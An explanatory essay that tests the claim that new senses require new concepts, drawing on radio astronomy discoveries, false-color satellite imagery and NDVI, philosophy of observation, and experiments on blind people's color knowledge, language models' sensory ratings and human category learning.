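In the early 1930s Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was looking for the cause of static on the company's transatlantic radio telephone calls. His antenna received waves 14.6 meters long and turned once every 20 minutes, so he could tell roughly where a noise came from. Thunderstorms accounted for some of the static, but he could not explain a faint, steady hiss. It rose and fell once a day, and he first suspected the sun, according to the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory's *Karl Jansky and the Discovery of Cosmic Radio Waves*.

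After a few months the direction of the strongest hiss had moved away from the sun, and the signal repeated every 23 hours and 56 minutes. NRAO's *Jansky's Experiment* explains why this is four minutes short of a day. The earth orbits the sun while it spins, so each year it turns once more relative to the stars than relative to the sun. Spread over a year, that extra turn shortens each cycle by 1,440 / 366 minutes, or about 3.9. A source among the stars therefore reaches the same place in the sky two hours earlier every month, while anything tied to the sun or to human working hours keeps to a 24-hour cycle. Jansky concluded that the source was far outside the solar system, and by 1933 he had traced the strongest emission to the center of the Milky Way.

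Jansky had no training in astronomy and had to learn how astronomers map the sky, but he could state this result with existing concepts. Few astronomers took it up. The American Institute of Physics cites a former Bell Labs scientist's remark that the discovery fell between two fields, because astronomers had no interest in radio and telephone engineers had none in signals from space.

Explaining the hiss did require a new category. All cosmic radiation then known was thermal, meaning that bodies gave it off because they were hot. Jansky and later Grote Reber, a radio engineer, found that the Milky Way's radio emission could not be thermal. Around 1950 physicists explained it as radiation from very fast electrons spiraling in magnetic fields, a process first observed in a particle accelerator in 1947.

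### The microwave background

In the 1960s two other Bell Labs researchers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, had a similar problem with a horn-shaped antenna that the company had built to receive signals bounced off a balloon satellite. The antenna picked up more noise than they could account for. They eliminated every source of equipment noise they could think of, but in 1965 they reported that the excess remained. It matched the radiation of a body about three degrees above absolute zero and came equally from all directions.

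The concept of this radiation was already 17 years old. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, who worked with the physicist George Gamow on the theory of a hot early universe, predicted that a cold remnant of the early heat should still fill space. A hot body radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 2.9 millimeters divided by its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). When the early universe first became transparent, its gas was at about 3,000 kelvins, so its glow peaked near 0.001 millimeters, just beyond the red. The universe has since expanded about 1,100 times and stretched the light by the same factor, so the glow now peaks near one millimeter, which matches a temperature of about 2.7 kelvins.

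Penzias and Wilson didn't know about this prediction. Neither did Robert Dicke, a Princeton physicist who had independently made a similar prediction and was building a receiver to look for the radiation. Kellermann and colleagues, who credit the original prediction to Gamow, describe several earlier missed chances to find it. Dicke could have detected the radiation in 1946 with an instrument he had built to measure water vapor in the air. Two Soviet scientists looking for evidence of the radiation found a 1961 Bell Labs report of excess noise, but they mistranslated the report and blamed the atmosphere.

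Much earlier, Andrew McKellar had found from absorption lines in starlight, without any radio equipment, that cyanogen molecules in interstellar space behaved as if something were keeping them at 2.3 kelvins. No known process could explain the figure, and nobody connected it with the prediction until after 1965. Evidence of the radiation had reached people in ordinary light, but they didn't recognize it.

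### 3C 273

By 1960 astronomers knew that many radio sources were distant galaxies, but they had not settled which visible object corresponded to 3C 273, number 273 in a Cambridge catalogue of radio sources. In August 1962 the moon passed in front of it, and Cyril Hazard and others timed its disappearance and return at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia to work out its position. Kellermann (2013), in *The Discovery of Quasars and Its Aftermath*, found that Hazard made an arithmetical error, so the position mattered mainly because it prompted Maarten Schmidt, an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), to look.

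Schmidt saw what appeared to be a fairly bright star with a faint wisp beside it. He assumed the wisp was the radio source, and in December 1962 he took the star's spectrum to rule the star out. The spectrum had broad bright lines at wavelengths he could not match to any element. According to Caltech, he was puzzling over it again about six weeks later when he noticed that several lines formed a series whose spacing and strength decreased steadily from red to blue, as those of hydrogen's Balmer lines do.

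The lines were in the wrong places for hydrogen, but they fitted if something had stretched all the wavelengths by the same factor. Hydrogen's blue-green line has a wavelength of 486.1 nanometers in the laboratory, and 486.1 × 1.158 = 562.9. Schmidt had measured a line at 563.2. Schmidt (1963), in *3C 273*, identified six lines in this way:

| Source of the line | Laboratory wavelength | Multiplied by 1.158 | Measured in 3C 273 |
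|---|---|---|---|
| Ionized magnesium | 279.8 nm | 324.0 nm | 323.9 nm |
| Hydrogen (n = 7) | 397.0 nm | 459.7 nm | 459.5 nm |
| Hydrogen (n = 6) | 410.2 nm | 475.0 nm | 475.3 nm |
| Hydrogen (n = 5) | 434.0 nm | 502.6 nm | 503.2 nm |
| Hydrogen (n = 4) | 486.1 nm | 562.9 nm | 563.2 nm |
| Oxygen without two of its electrons | 500.7 nm | 579.8 nm | 579.2 nm |

Hydrogen's red line should then appear in the infrared, at about 760 nanometers. *Optical Observations of the Radio Source 3C 273* reports a strong line near 759 and attributes the small difference to absorption by the earth's atmosphere.

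Astronomers call such a stretch a redshift. If the expansion of the universe caused it, 3C 273 was receding at 47,400 kilometers a second and about 1.6 billion light-years away. To look as bright as it does from that distance, it would have to give off about 100 times as much visible light as the luminous galaxies that astronomers had matched with radio sources. Schmidt also considered a star only about 10 kilometers in radius, whose gravity would stretch the light. But the last line in the table is the forbidden oxygen line that astronomers had once attributed to nebulium, and it comes only from very thin gas. He judged it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for such a compact star to produce both that line and ordinary lines with the same shift and without smearing them out.

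Astronomers had no category for such an object, though they had most of the ideas needed to form one. They had measured redshifts for decades, and in 1943 Carl Seyfert had described six galaxies with unusually active centers. The physicist Hong-Yee Chiu coined the word "quasar" in 1964, and the *Astrophysical Journal* did not accept it until 1970. The current explanation, that matter falling toward a huge black hole supplies the energy, dates from 1969.

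Astronomers could have recognized quasars two years earlier, from another radio source, 3C 48. In November 1960 John Bolton of Caltech wrote in a letter that its spectrum suggested a redshift of 0.367, which would make it far brighter than any known object. According to Kellermann, Bolton then apparently discussed it with Ira Bowen, the physicist who had solved the nebulium puzzle. Bowen and the astronomer Jesse Greenstein rejected the idea because the laboratory wavelengths it implied were inconsistent by 0.3 to 0.4 nanometers. Schmidt later accepted differences of up to 0.6 nanometers, although his lines were broad and his measurements rough. Greenstein instead attributed the spectrum to rare elements in the remains of an exploded star. Years later he said he had rejected the redshift because he already had a reputation as a radical and was afraid to propose something so extreme.

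Once Schmidt had explained 3C 273, he and Greenstein looked again at the same spectrum of 3C 48 and immediately found a redshift of 0.3679. Bolton had already proposed this explanation, but astronomers had not accepted it, mainly because they found the implied brightness unbelievable.

Quasars are also weak support for the idea that a new sense brings new concepts. The starlike object in 3C 273 appears in observations from as early as 1887, and astronomers had catalogued at least three similar objects as variable stars in our own galaxy. Radio telescopes showed which of the many faint points of light deserved attention. Schmidt then measured the redshift from spectral lines mostly in the visible range.

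### Pulsars

Pulsars show a different way of missing a signal. In 1962 and 1963 Margaret Clark, a graduate student at Cambridge, found that some radio sources flickered over one or two seconds when they were close to the sun in the sky. Senior colleagues suspected faulty equipment, but she persuaded them that the flicker was real. She could detect it because her telescope responded unusually quickly to changes in signal strength. Antony Hewish then designed a large telescope with an even faster response to study the flicker, which comes from irregularities in the gas streaming from the sun.

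In 1967 Hewish's student Jocelyn Bell was reading miles of paper charts from this telescope when she noticed a patch of "scruff" that she could not explain. It returned at the same time each day by the stars, not by the sun, as Jansky's hiss had. Faster recordings showed a regular pulse every 1.34 seconds. Each pulse lasts only about 0.04 seconds, so a receiver that averaged its signal over ten seconds would show a steady level about 3% as high as the pulses, indistinguishable from other faint sources. Earlier radio telescopes could receive the right wavelengths, but many would have averaged the pulses away.

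Nobody had a category for radio sources that pulse every second or so, and Bell and Hewish briefly considered whether the signals came from "little green men". Astronomers soon settled on rapidly rotating neutron stars, extremely dense bodies whose beams of radio waves sweep past the earth on each turn. The category of neutron stars had existed for 33 years, since Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky proposed it in 1934, but Bell and Hewish did not know of the proposal and it played no part in the discovery.

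Charles Schisler, a US Air Force officer at a radar station in Alaska, independently found ten pulsars at around the same time. He had learned to navigate by the stars as a bomber pilot, so he knew that a signal repeating every 23 hours and 56 minutes could not come from a Soviet missile. At a library in Fairbanks, he worked out that one signal came from the Crab Nebula, the remains of an exploded star. His work stayed secret for decades, until after the Air Force had shut down the radar.

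### How much depended on new instruments

In *Cosmic Discovery* (2019, first published in 1981), Harwit looked for patterns in the history of astronomical discoveries. He found that most were unexpected, unrelated to the theories of the time and made by outsiders. He also found that major discoveries followed major innovations in instruments, and that a new instrument soon exhausts its capacity for discovery. In a review, the engineer Reeve notes that the book covers 43 types of discovery since 1798, and that the theory that explained a discovery almost always came long after it.

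*The Exploration of the Unknown* by Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues, which predates the 2009 paper of the same title, lists 17 key radio discoveries and what made each possible. Eleven did not result directly from theory. Two of those eleven, including the microwave background, had been predicted, but the predictions played no part in their discovery. The paper does not count pulsars as predicted, presumably because Baade and Zwicky had predicted neutron stars but not their pulses. Both papers argue for building versatile telescopes, so their authors had a reason to emphasize surprises, but the dates and the neglected predictions are not in dispute.

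Only four of the 17 discoveries have newly opened wavelengths listed among their causes. Sharper time resolution contributed to five, as did sharper angular resolution, the ability to separate nearby points in the sky. All 17 required radio equipment because humans cannot sense radio waves, but most came from measuring more finely in a range that astronomers could already receive. *Radio Stars in the Era of New Observatories* (2025) gives the more recent example of fast radio bursts, which Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported in 2007. Nobody had found them before because nobody had searched on such short timescales.

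The first half of the umwelt argument is right that new kinds of measurement reveal things people had never imagined. According to *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (2016), several studies have found that at least half of the major discoveries in astronomy were unexpected. The second half does not fit what happened afterwards, because people mostly explained these phenomena with new combinations of existing concepts. Existing beliefs sometimes delayed discoveries more than missing concepts did. In 1968 the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory turned down a proposal to search for water in space with a 140-foot telescope because theory suggested that the signal would be too weak. Other astronomers soon found a remarkably strong signal with an antenna only six meters wide.

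### Turning bands into colors

Jansky and Bell could follow their signals as a line on paper because they needed only one number at a time. A satellite camera records several numbers for every spot on the ground, and people often view them as a *false-color image*, a picture whose colors stand for measurements other than the scene's visible colors.

The American Landsat satellites have recorded images of the earth's land since 1972. Landsat 8, launched in 2013, measures light in 11 wavelength ranges, called *bands*, five of them visible and six infrared. A screen makes all its colors from red, green and blue lights, so whoever makes the picture must choose one band to control each light. In a natural-color image, the red, green and blue bands control the lights of the same colors. In one common false-color image, the near-infrared band controls the red light, the red band controls the green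 light and the green band controls the blue light.

This mapping is useful because of how leaves reflect light. NASA's *Measuring Vegetation (NDVI & EVI)* explains that chlorophyll absorbs visible light for photosynthesis, while the leaf's cell structure strongly reflects near-infrared light. NASA's illustration shows healthy vegetation reflecting 8% of visible light and 50% of near-infrared light, and sparse or unhealthy vegetation reflecting 30% of visible light and 40% of near-infrared light. NASA describes these numbers as representative and notes that real vegetation varies much more.

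Screens set each light on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that a reflectance of 50% gives full brightness and that all the visible bands have the same reflectance. The settings for the red, green and blue lights are then:

| | Natural color | Near-infrared shown as red |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy vegetation | 41, 41, 41 (very dark gray) | 255, 41, 41 (bright red) |
| Sparse or dying vegetation | 153, 153, 153 (medium gray) | 204, 153, 153 (dull pink) |

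Leaves reflect a little more green light than red or blue, so forests look dark green in natural color. In the false-color image they are bright red, and a viewer can learn in a minute that red stands for leaves. The red doesn't resemble a leaf's natural appearance, just as the red and blue in the coin display didn't resemble heads and tails.

The same two measurements can also give a single number, the Normalized Difference Vegetation Index (NDVI):

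NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

NASA's reflectance figures, with visible light standing in for red, give healthy vegetation an index of (0.50 − 0.08) / (0.50 + 0.08) = 0.42 / 0.58 ≈ 0.72. Sparse or dying vegetation has an index of (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14. NASA gives typical values of 0.1 or less for rock, sand and snow, 0.2 to 0.3 for shrub and grassland, and 0.6 to 0.8 for rainforest. The index for water is about −0.2, according to eCampusOntario's *Vegetation and Fire*.

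Dividing by the sum removes the effect of brightness, so scientists can compare places and dates with different lighting. If a thin cloud halves the light from the healthy leaves in both bands, the readings become 0.25 and 0.04, and the index is still 0.21 / 0.29 ≈ 0.72. Subtracting the 20-year average for the same month shows where plants are doing unusually well or badly. NASA's map for August 1993 shows lush growth in the northern Great Plains, where heavy rain had caused floods, and poor growth in the dry eastern states.

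The vegetation index uses near-infrared light, which the human eye cannot see, but it is a full concept because people use it to classify land, predict harvests and reason about drought. Learning it takes only basic arithmetic. It also matches fairly closely what farmers already knew, that healthy plants have a lot of green leaf.

### What one image leaves out

Each false-color image shows three of Landsat 8's 11 bands and leaves out the other eight, so there are 165 possible choices of bands. By the data processing inequality, the image cannot contain more information about the scene than all 11 readings do, and it usually contains less. Four images can show every band, but the viewer then has to remember four colors for each spot and work out how they combine.

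The choice of bands determines which categories are easy to see. Snow and low clouds both reflect nearly all visible light, so both look white in natural-color images. In the shortwave infrared, at about 1.6 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), snow absorbs most of the light while clouds of water droplets still reflect much of it. By contrast, clear water and water full of microscopic algae can have visibly different colors, but both absorb nearly all infrared light.

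| | Red, green and blue bands | Shortwave infrared, near-infrared and red bands |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | White | Blue-green |
| Low cloud | White | White |
| Clear lake | Dark blue | Nearly black |
| Lake with algae | Green | Nearly black |

A viewer with only the natural-color image could not separate snow from cloud by color, and a viewer with only the infrared image could miss the algae. Both would have normal eyesight and images of the same place at the same moment. Someone who compared their conclusions might mistakenly attribute the differences to the viewers' concepts instead of their images.

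A calculated quantity can also obscure differences. Suppose healthy leaves cover 8% of a field and the rest is bare soil that reflects 25% of visible and 30% of near-infrared light. The whole field then reflects about 23.6% and 31.6%, and its index is 0.14, the same as for NASA's sparse or dying vegetation. The index alone cannot distinguish a few healthy seedlings from a dying crop, although other bands or a visit to the field might. It also changes little between very dense forests, which is one reason NASA's scientists developed an improved version.

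The vegetation index comes from a formula, so it is not one of the 165 images. Viewers who looked through all 165 would see many places where plants are red or green, but somebody had to think of dividing a difference by a sum to get the index. People who can see a machine's measurements may still need someone to find the right calculation.

### Observing or only inferring

A defender of the umwelt argument might say that people looking at a false-color image observe only a screen and infer everything else. Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades.

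Paul Humphreys, in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), distinguished three ways in which instruments enlarge human abilities. In *extrapolation*, an instrument extends a sense further along a scale it already covers, as an optical telescope does for sight. In *conversion*, it presents to one sense what another could detect, as when sonar displays echoes on a screen. In *augmentation*, it detects something no human sense can. Jansky's antenna is a clear case of augmentation. A near-infrared image is harder to classify. It extends sight to longer wavelengths, but it could also count as conversion, since skin can feel strong infrared, or as augmentation, since nobody can feel the infrared that a distant leaf reflects. The umwelt argument is most plausible for augmentation, which includes most of radio astronomy.

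Bas van Fraassen takes the strictest view of observation. He holds that science should aim for theories that are right about what is observable by unaided human senses. He counts Jupiter's moons as observable because a traveler who went close enough would see them. Nobody could see a microbe by moving closer, so he does not think people observe microbes through a microscope. He compares the microscope's image to a rainbow, which everybody can see and photograph although there is no object where it appears to be. He would presumably treat a false-color image the same way, as something new to look at, and suspend judgment on whether the infrared light it is supposed to show exists.

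Ian Hacking argued that microscopes show real structures because instruments that depend on quite different physical processes often produce the same picture. He thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if such different processes had produced the same artifact. Astronomers have similar evidence for 3C 273. Its radio emission comes from two places, and Schmidt reported that one was within one second of arc (1/3,600 of a degree) of the visible star and the other was equally close to the far end of the wisp. However, this argument is an inference to the best explanation, a form of reasoning that van Fraassen rejects.

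Toon's *Empiricism for cyborgs* (2014) starts from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, which holds that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if it plays the role that memory would. Toon asks us to imagine a Martian with a microscope inside its head, which we would readily say perceives microbes. A scientist with a microscope on the table differs only in where the instrument is, and Toon argues that the skull is an arbitrary boundary. On this view, the microscope is part of the scientist's perception, and microbes are observable even on van Fraassen's terms.

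Clark and Chalmers required that the notebook be always at hand and that its owner trust it automatically. One objection Toon considers is that scientists do not treat instruments like that. Penzias and Wilson, for example, spent a long time looking for a fault in their antenna. Toon replies that a Martian who sometimes doubted its microscope eye would still be perceiving with it. He also concedes that van Fraassen could refuse to count a person together with an instrument as one of "us", in which case the debate depends on what a person is.

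The comparison with a Martian works less well for Landsat. A Martian with 11 kinds of light receptor would presumably see differences in all 11 bands at once, but a person at a screen sees three, usually chosen by someone else. The image is also often a composite of images taken over 8 to 30 days. Toon's argument may therefore show that a microscopist observes microbes, but not that someone looking at a satellite image observes everything the satellite measured.

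None of these positions helps the umwelt argument much, because that argument is about concepts. Van Fraassen, who is the least willing to extend observation, doesn't deny that people understand what a microbe is supposed to be. Suspending judgment on whether microbes exist requires a concept of a microbe. Jansky, Schmidt and Bell reached their conclusions by inference, so anyone who argues that people only infer such things accepts that they can form the concepts.

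### Concepts that left no record

The historical evidence has a serious selection problem, because historians can list only concepts that people managed to form. If some signals came from things no human could conceive of, the lists of Harwit and of Wilkinson and colleagues would look just as they do now. Wilkinson and colleagues begin their paper with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's suspicion that the universe is "queerer than we CAN suppose", which is close to the strong version of the umwelt argument.

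Harwit tried to estimate how much astronomers have yet to find. His method resembles the way ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two very different kinds of instrument each reveal ten phenomena, and two phenomena are on both lists, then the second kind found a fifth of what the first found. It therefore probably finds about a fifth of everything there is, so the total is about 50. Astronomers would have seen 18 of these, or 36%. Harwit himself estimated that they had seen perhaps 30% to 40% of all major phenomena. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that one may doubt the precision of this figure.

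The method misses phenomena that people cannot conceive of. A fish that no net can hold never appears in either catch, so it does not affect the estimate. Likewise, nobody would list a phenomenon as discovered without recognizing it as one. Harwit's estimate therefore covers only undiscovered phenomena that people could recognize if instruments revealed them.

Unexplained signals do not settle the matter either. Radio surveys regularly find sources that appear and then fade. *The Dawes Review 13* (2025) describes how astronomers try to identify them using other radio data, archival observations at other wavelengths and new observations. It concludes that one such object will probably never be identified. A faded source may remain unidentified because it left too little data or because nobody has a concept for it, and the record looks much the same in both cases.

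The selection problem limits what we can prove from history, but it does not save premise 5, because the counterexamples are still valid. The missing cases could show at most that humans cannot grasp some other concepts, not that a lack of receptors is the reason.

### Three lights and thousands of features

Astronomers and geographers also had an easier task than people who study large neural networks, because they had fewer quantities to represent. A pulsar's signal is one number that changes over time, and Landsat 8 supplies 11 numbers for each spot. The internal activity of a network trained on telescope data might break down into thousands of *features*, which are patterns that respond to some property of the input, but a screen has only three primary colors with which to display them.

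There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three of 1,000 features to show in an image. A person viewing one image every second, without sleeping, would need more than five years to see them all. Even then, the images could fail to show the network's category. If the category depended on 20 features in the way that parity depends on five bits, no image of three features would reveal anything about it.

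Position, movement and sound can carry a few more numbers, but not thousands. People can also display the result of a calculation, as they do with the vegetation index. A researcher could connect a red light to the network's final answer so that everyone could see which cases belong to its category, but like the doctor, they would have to consult the machine about each new case.

People have had the most success with long lists of measurements when they found a short rule behind them. Schmidt's six lines seemed unrelated until he saw that one factor, 1.158, accounted for all of them. One factor was enough because a single process had stretched all the light equally. A network's category may have no short rule behind it, and choosing better colors would not supply one.

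## Experiments on missing senses and on learnable categories

The history of astronomy records only the concepts people managed to form, whereas an experimenter can choose a concept beforehand and count failures as well as successes. Psychologists have run two groups of experiments that bear on the umwelt argument. One tests what people who lack a sense know about the things that sense detects. The other gives people all the relevant information and measures which categories they can learn from it.

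### What people born blind know about color

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand color. A blind person who had heard that marigolds are yellow might think that "yellow" named their texture. Premise 5 implies the same, because a person without sight has no receptors for color, just as nobody has receptors for radio waves.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and 35 more sighted adults online. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile. They then correlated the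 two groups' results, where 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs in the same order and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How consistently sighted people described their piles (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The last column is evidence against the idea that blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. Color was by far the easiest feature to describe, since "black and white" covers pandas, skunks and zebras, but the blind and sighted groups agreed least about it. Only sighted participants made a white pile of polar bears, sheep and swans. Every blind participant's color sorting was distinguishable from that of the sighted group.

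Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Between 30% and 50% of the blind participants said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as most fish do. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so 75% of sighted participants answered that sharks have skin.

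Inference of this kind works badly for color, because knowing that an animal is a bird reveals little about whether it is white. But the result for color may reflect how sighted people talk more than it reflects blindness. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to the paper under the title *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If that is right, the blind participants may never have received the information they needed. Kim and colleagues also note that people in industrial societies know rather little about animals, and that blind adults may know the colors of common fruits and vegetables better.

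The sorting task tested facts about particular animals, but someone can have the concept of color without knowing that flamingos are pink. A later study by some of the same researchers is therefore more relevant to the umwelt argument. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the three experiments. When participants named a common color for each of 54 objects, only half of the blind group said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all of the sighted group did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in color, and thought it less likely that two books would.

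The researchers then asked participants to imagine an island whose people used unfamiliar things, such as green gems called "Enly" that supply power. Participants judged how likely the next example of each thing was to have the same color. Neither group had seen these objects, and the two groups gave similar answers. They also gave similar explanations of why things have their colors. About half of each group said that convention fixes the colors of objects like stop signs, and about a quarter said that the color makes such objects easier to see.

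So blind participants could use the concept of color to predict and reason, including about new objects. They often lacked facts, each of which a sighted person could tell them in a sentence.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues studied how blind people make such predictions by asking 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colors each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants. Both groups gave more colors to objects whose function benefits from them. In explaining similar answers, a sighted participant recalled that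 the fairy tale books at home were colorful, while a blind participant reasoned from the maker's purpose, saying that such books are for children and that colors attract a child's attention.

### Visual associations without vision

Asifa Majid, a psychologist at Oxford, worked with Laura Speed and others on the broader question of how strongly people connect ordinary words with each sense. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), Speed, Poort and colleagues asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate 100 nouns from 0 to 5 on how much people experience each thing by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations within the body. Most of the blind participants were blind from birth or lost their sight by the age of one, and six could still tell light from dark.

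The average visual ratings were 4.09 for the blind group and 4.36 for the sighted group, a difference that could be due to chance. Blind participants gave higher ratings for touch, 3.35 against 2.74. The groups agreed less about how visual individual words were, with a correlation of 0.55 for vision against 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell. Blind participants rated satin and kerosene as more visual than sighted participants did, and perfume as less visual, perhaps because they had little experience of the bottles.

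The researchers asked what *people* experience because they expected blind participants to answer 0 for vision if asked about themselves. The ratings therefore show that blind people know how others perceive things, but not that they share the experience. A sample of 17 people could also easily miss a modest difference between the groups.

Other work finds shared general knowledge with differences in detail. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagree more about how similar two birds or two mammals are than about how similar two places are. Blind participants in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* shared much knowledge with sighted ones but listed fewer perceptual features of animals. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018)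 found that people blind from an early age also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

Blind and sighted people may represent colors differently in the brain. Speed and colleagues cite an imaging study by Bottini and colleagues in which thinking about color and action concepts activated temporal regions in blind people but an area involved in early visual processing in sighted people. The two groups can represent many of the same facts by different means, like Vlerick's two creatures, who locate a point in different ways.

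### What a learner misses when it has only text

Language models provide a more extreme test, because a model trained only on text has no senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with human ratings from existing large surveys. The models received the same instructions as the people and rated the words on the same 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as emotion and how easily a word calls up an image, six covered the senses, and five covered movements of parts of the body.

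The researchers treated GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images too. They asked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Emotion, imagery and similar (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
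|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (text) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The text-only models matched people on six of the 14 scales in the first group and on none of the 22 in the other two. This gap is an effect of missing sensory access, and it fits the weak version of the umwelt argument. Training on text recovers much of how people feel about a flower, but much less of how they smell it or handle it.

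Xu and colleagues also found that the models trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision. But images cannot account for all of GPT-4's lead, because Gemini was also trained on images and scored 0 on the senses. The models may also differ in size and in much else about their training.

Researchers disagree about which models are text-only. Hauptman and colleagues put their question about colorful objects to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues assume that GPT-4 also learned from images. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. On the difference in colorfulness between the two objects in a pair, its answers correlated with blind people's (0.6) but not significantly with sighted people's (0.23). If the model did learn from images, the experiment is weaker evidence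 about what language alone can teach.

The models in these experiments are old, but newer ones also differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 models to repeat two experiments in which people list the properties that come to mind for a word. It reports a large, consistent gap between models and people on abstract concepts, which the researchers connect to the way people tie these concepts to bodily and emotional experience. This makes it harder to divide concepts neatly into those that need senses and those that a model can learn from text.

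Training can partly close the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how people experience words through the senses and the body. The correlation between the model's grouping of English words and the grouping in people's ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72, or to 0.58 when the training ratings were Dutch. Training that presented the information as questions and answers helped much less, so some of the gain may be skill at one form of test. The model's taste and smell ratings improved least, probably because most words score near 0 on those scales, which gives the model little to learn from.

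### Borrowing from those who can sense

One objection is that blind people and language models learn about the senses they lack from people who have them. Sighted people have named and discussed colors for thousands of years, and blind people learn from that talk. Wu and colleagues' model likewise needed ratings from people with working senses. If a machine has a unique sensor, no community has already put its categories into words, so nobody could learn about them in this way.

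The objection is correct that people born blind borrow their knowledge of color from sighted people. But this borrowing is a translation from a mind that senses something to one that doesn't, which is impossible according to the umwelt argument. People born blind have no receptors for color and can still classify, predict and reason with it, so for them color belongs in the same cell of the table of four cases as bee purple. A defender of the strong version of the argument would have to explain why the translation works between a sighted person and a blind one but could never work between a machine and a person.

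A defender of the umwelt argument could point out that blind and sighted people have similar brains, live in the same society and share nearly all their other concepts. A machine might share very little with us, which could make its categories much harder to teach. This is the best form of the objection, and experiments on blind people cannot answer it. However, it attributes the difficulty to a lack of common ground rather than to new senses, and a machine with ordinary cameras might share just as little with us.

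People can also learn about an unseen quantity from instruments instead of borrowing from others. Herschel learned about infrared from thermometers, since nobody could see it and describe it to him. The blind participants had no instrument when they sorted their cards. With a device that spoke the color of whatever it pointed at, and the animals or good photographs of them, they could have put the polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile for themselves.

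### Six ways to sort eight objects

The second group of experiments involves objects that anyone with normal sight can tell apart, so access to the relevant properties is not in question. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961), in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, used eight objects that differ in three ways, for example black or white, triangle or square, and large or small. There are 70 ways to pick four of them as members of a category. Many of these categories follow the same rule applied to different properties, such as "black" and "large", which leaves six distinct types.

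| Type | An example of a category | Mentions of a property in a short rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 |
| III | Large black objects and small triangles | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the properties black, triangular and large | 5 |
| V | Black objects except the large black square, plus the large white square | 6 |
| VI | Objects with an odd number of the properties black, triangular and large | 10 |

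Participants saw one object at a time, guessed whether it belonged to the category and then learned the right answer. Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and then type VI. Nosofsky and colleagues found the same order when they repeated the experiment in 1994. Type VI is the parity rule from the ten-bit example, with three properties instead of ten.

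The order of difficulty depends on how people approach the task. Kurtz and colleagues (2013), in *Human Learning of Elemental Category Structures*, ran eight experiments and found that type II was easier than type IV only under particular conditions. Under others, the two were equally difficult or type IV was easier. The results suggest that putting the rule into words helps people learn type II, which has a compact verbal rule.

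In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman (2000) tested 41 types of category and found that difficulty was proportional to *Boolean complexity*, the length of the shortest formula for the category that uses only "and", "or" and "not". He proposed this as a general law. The last column of the table gives this length as the number of properties the formula mentions. Type II, for instance, is "(black and triangle) or (white and square)", which mentions four.

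Feldman gave types III, IV and V a length of 6 each, which matched the equal difficulty that Shepard and colleagues had found. But his method for shortening formulas did not always find the shortest one. Type III can be written as "(large and black) or (small and triangle)", with four mentions, and type IV as "(large and (black or triangle)) or (black and triangle)", with five. The corrected lengths fit the classic order of difficulty less well, since types II and III tie. Length is still a good rough guide to difficulty, and type VI still has by far the longest formula.

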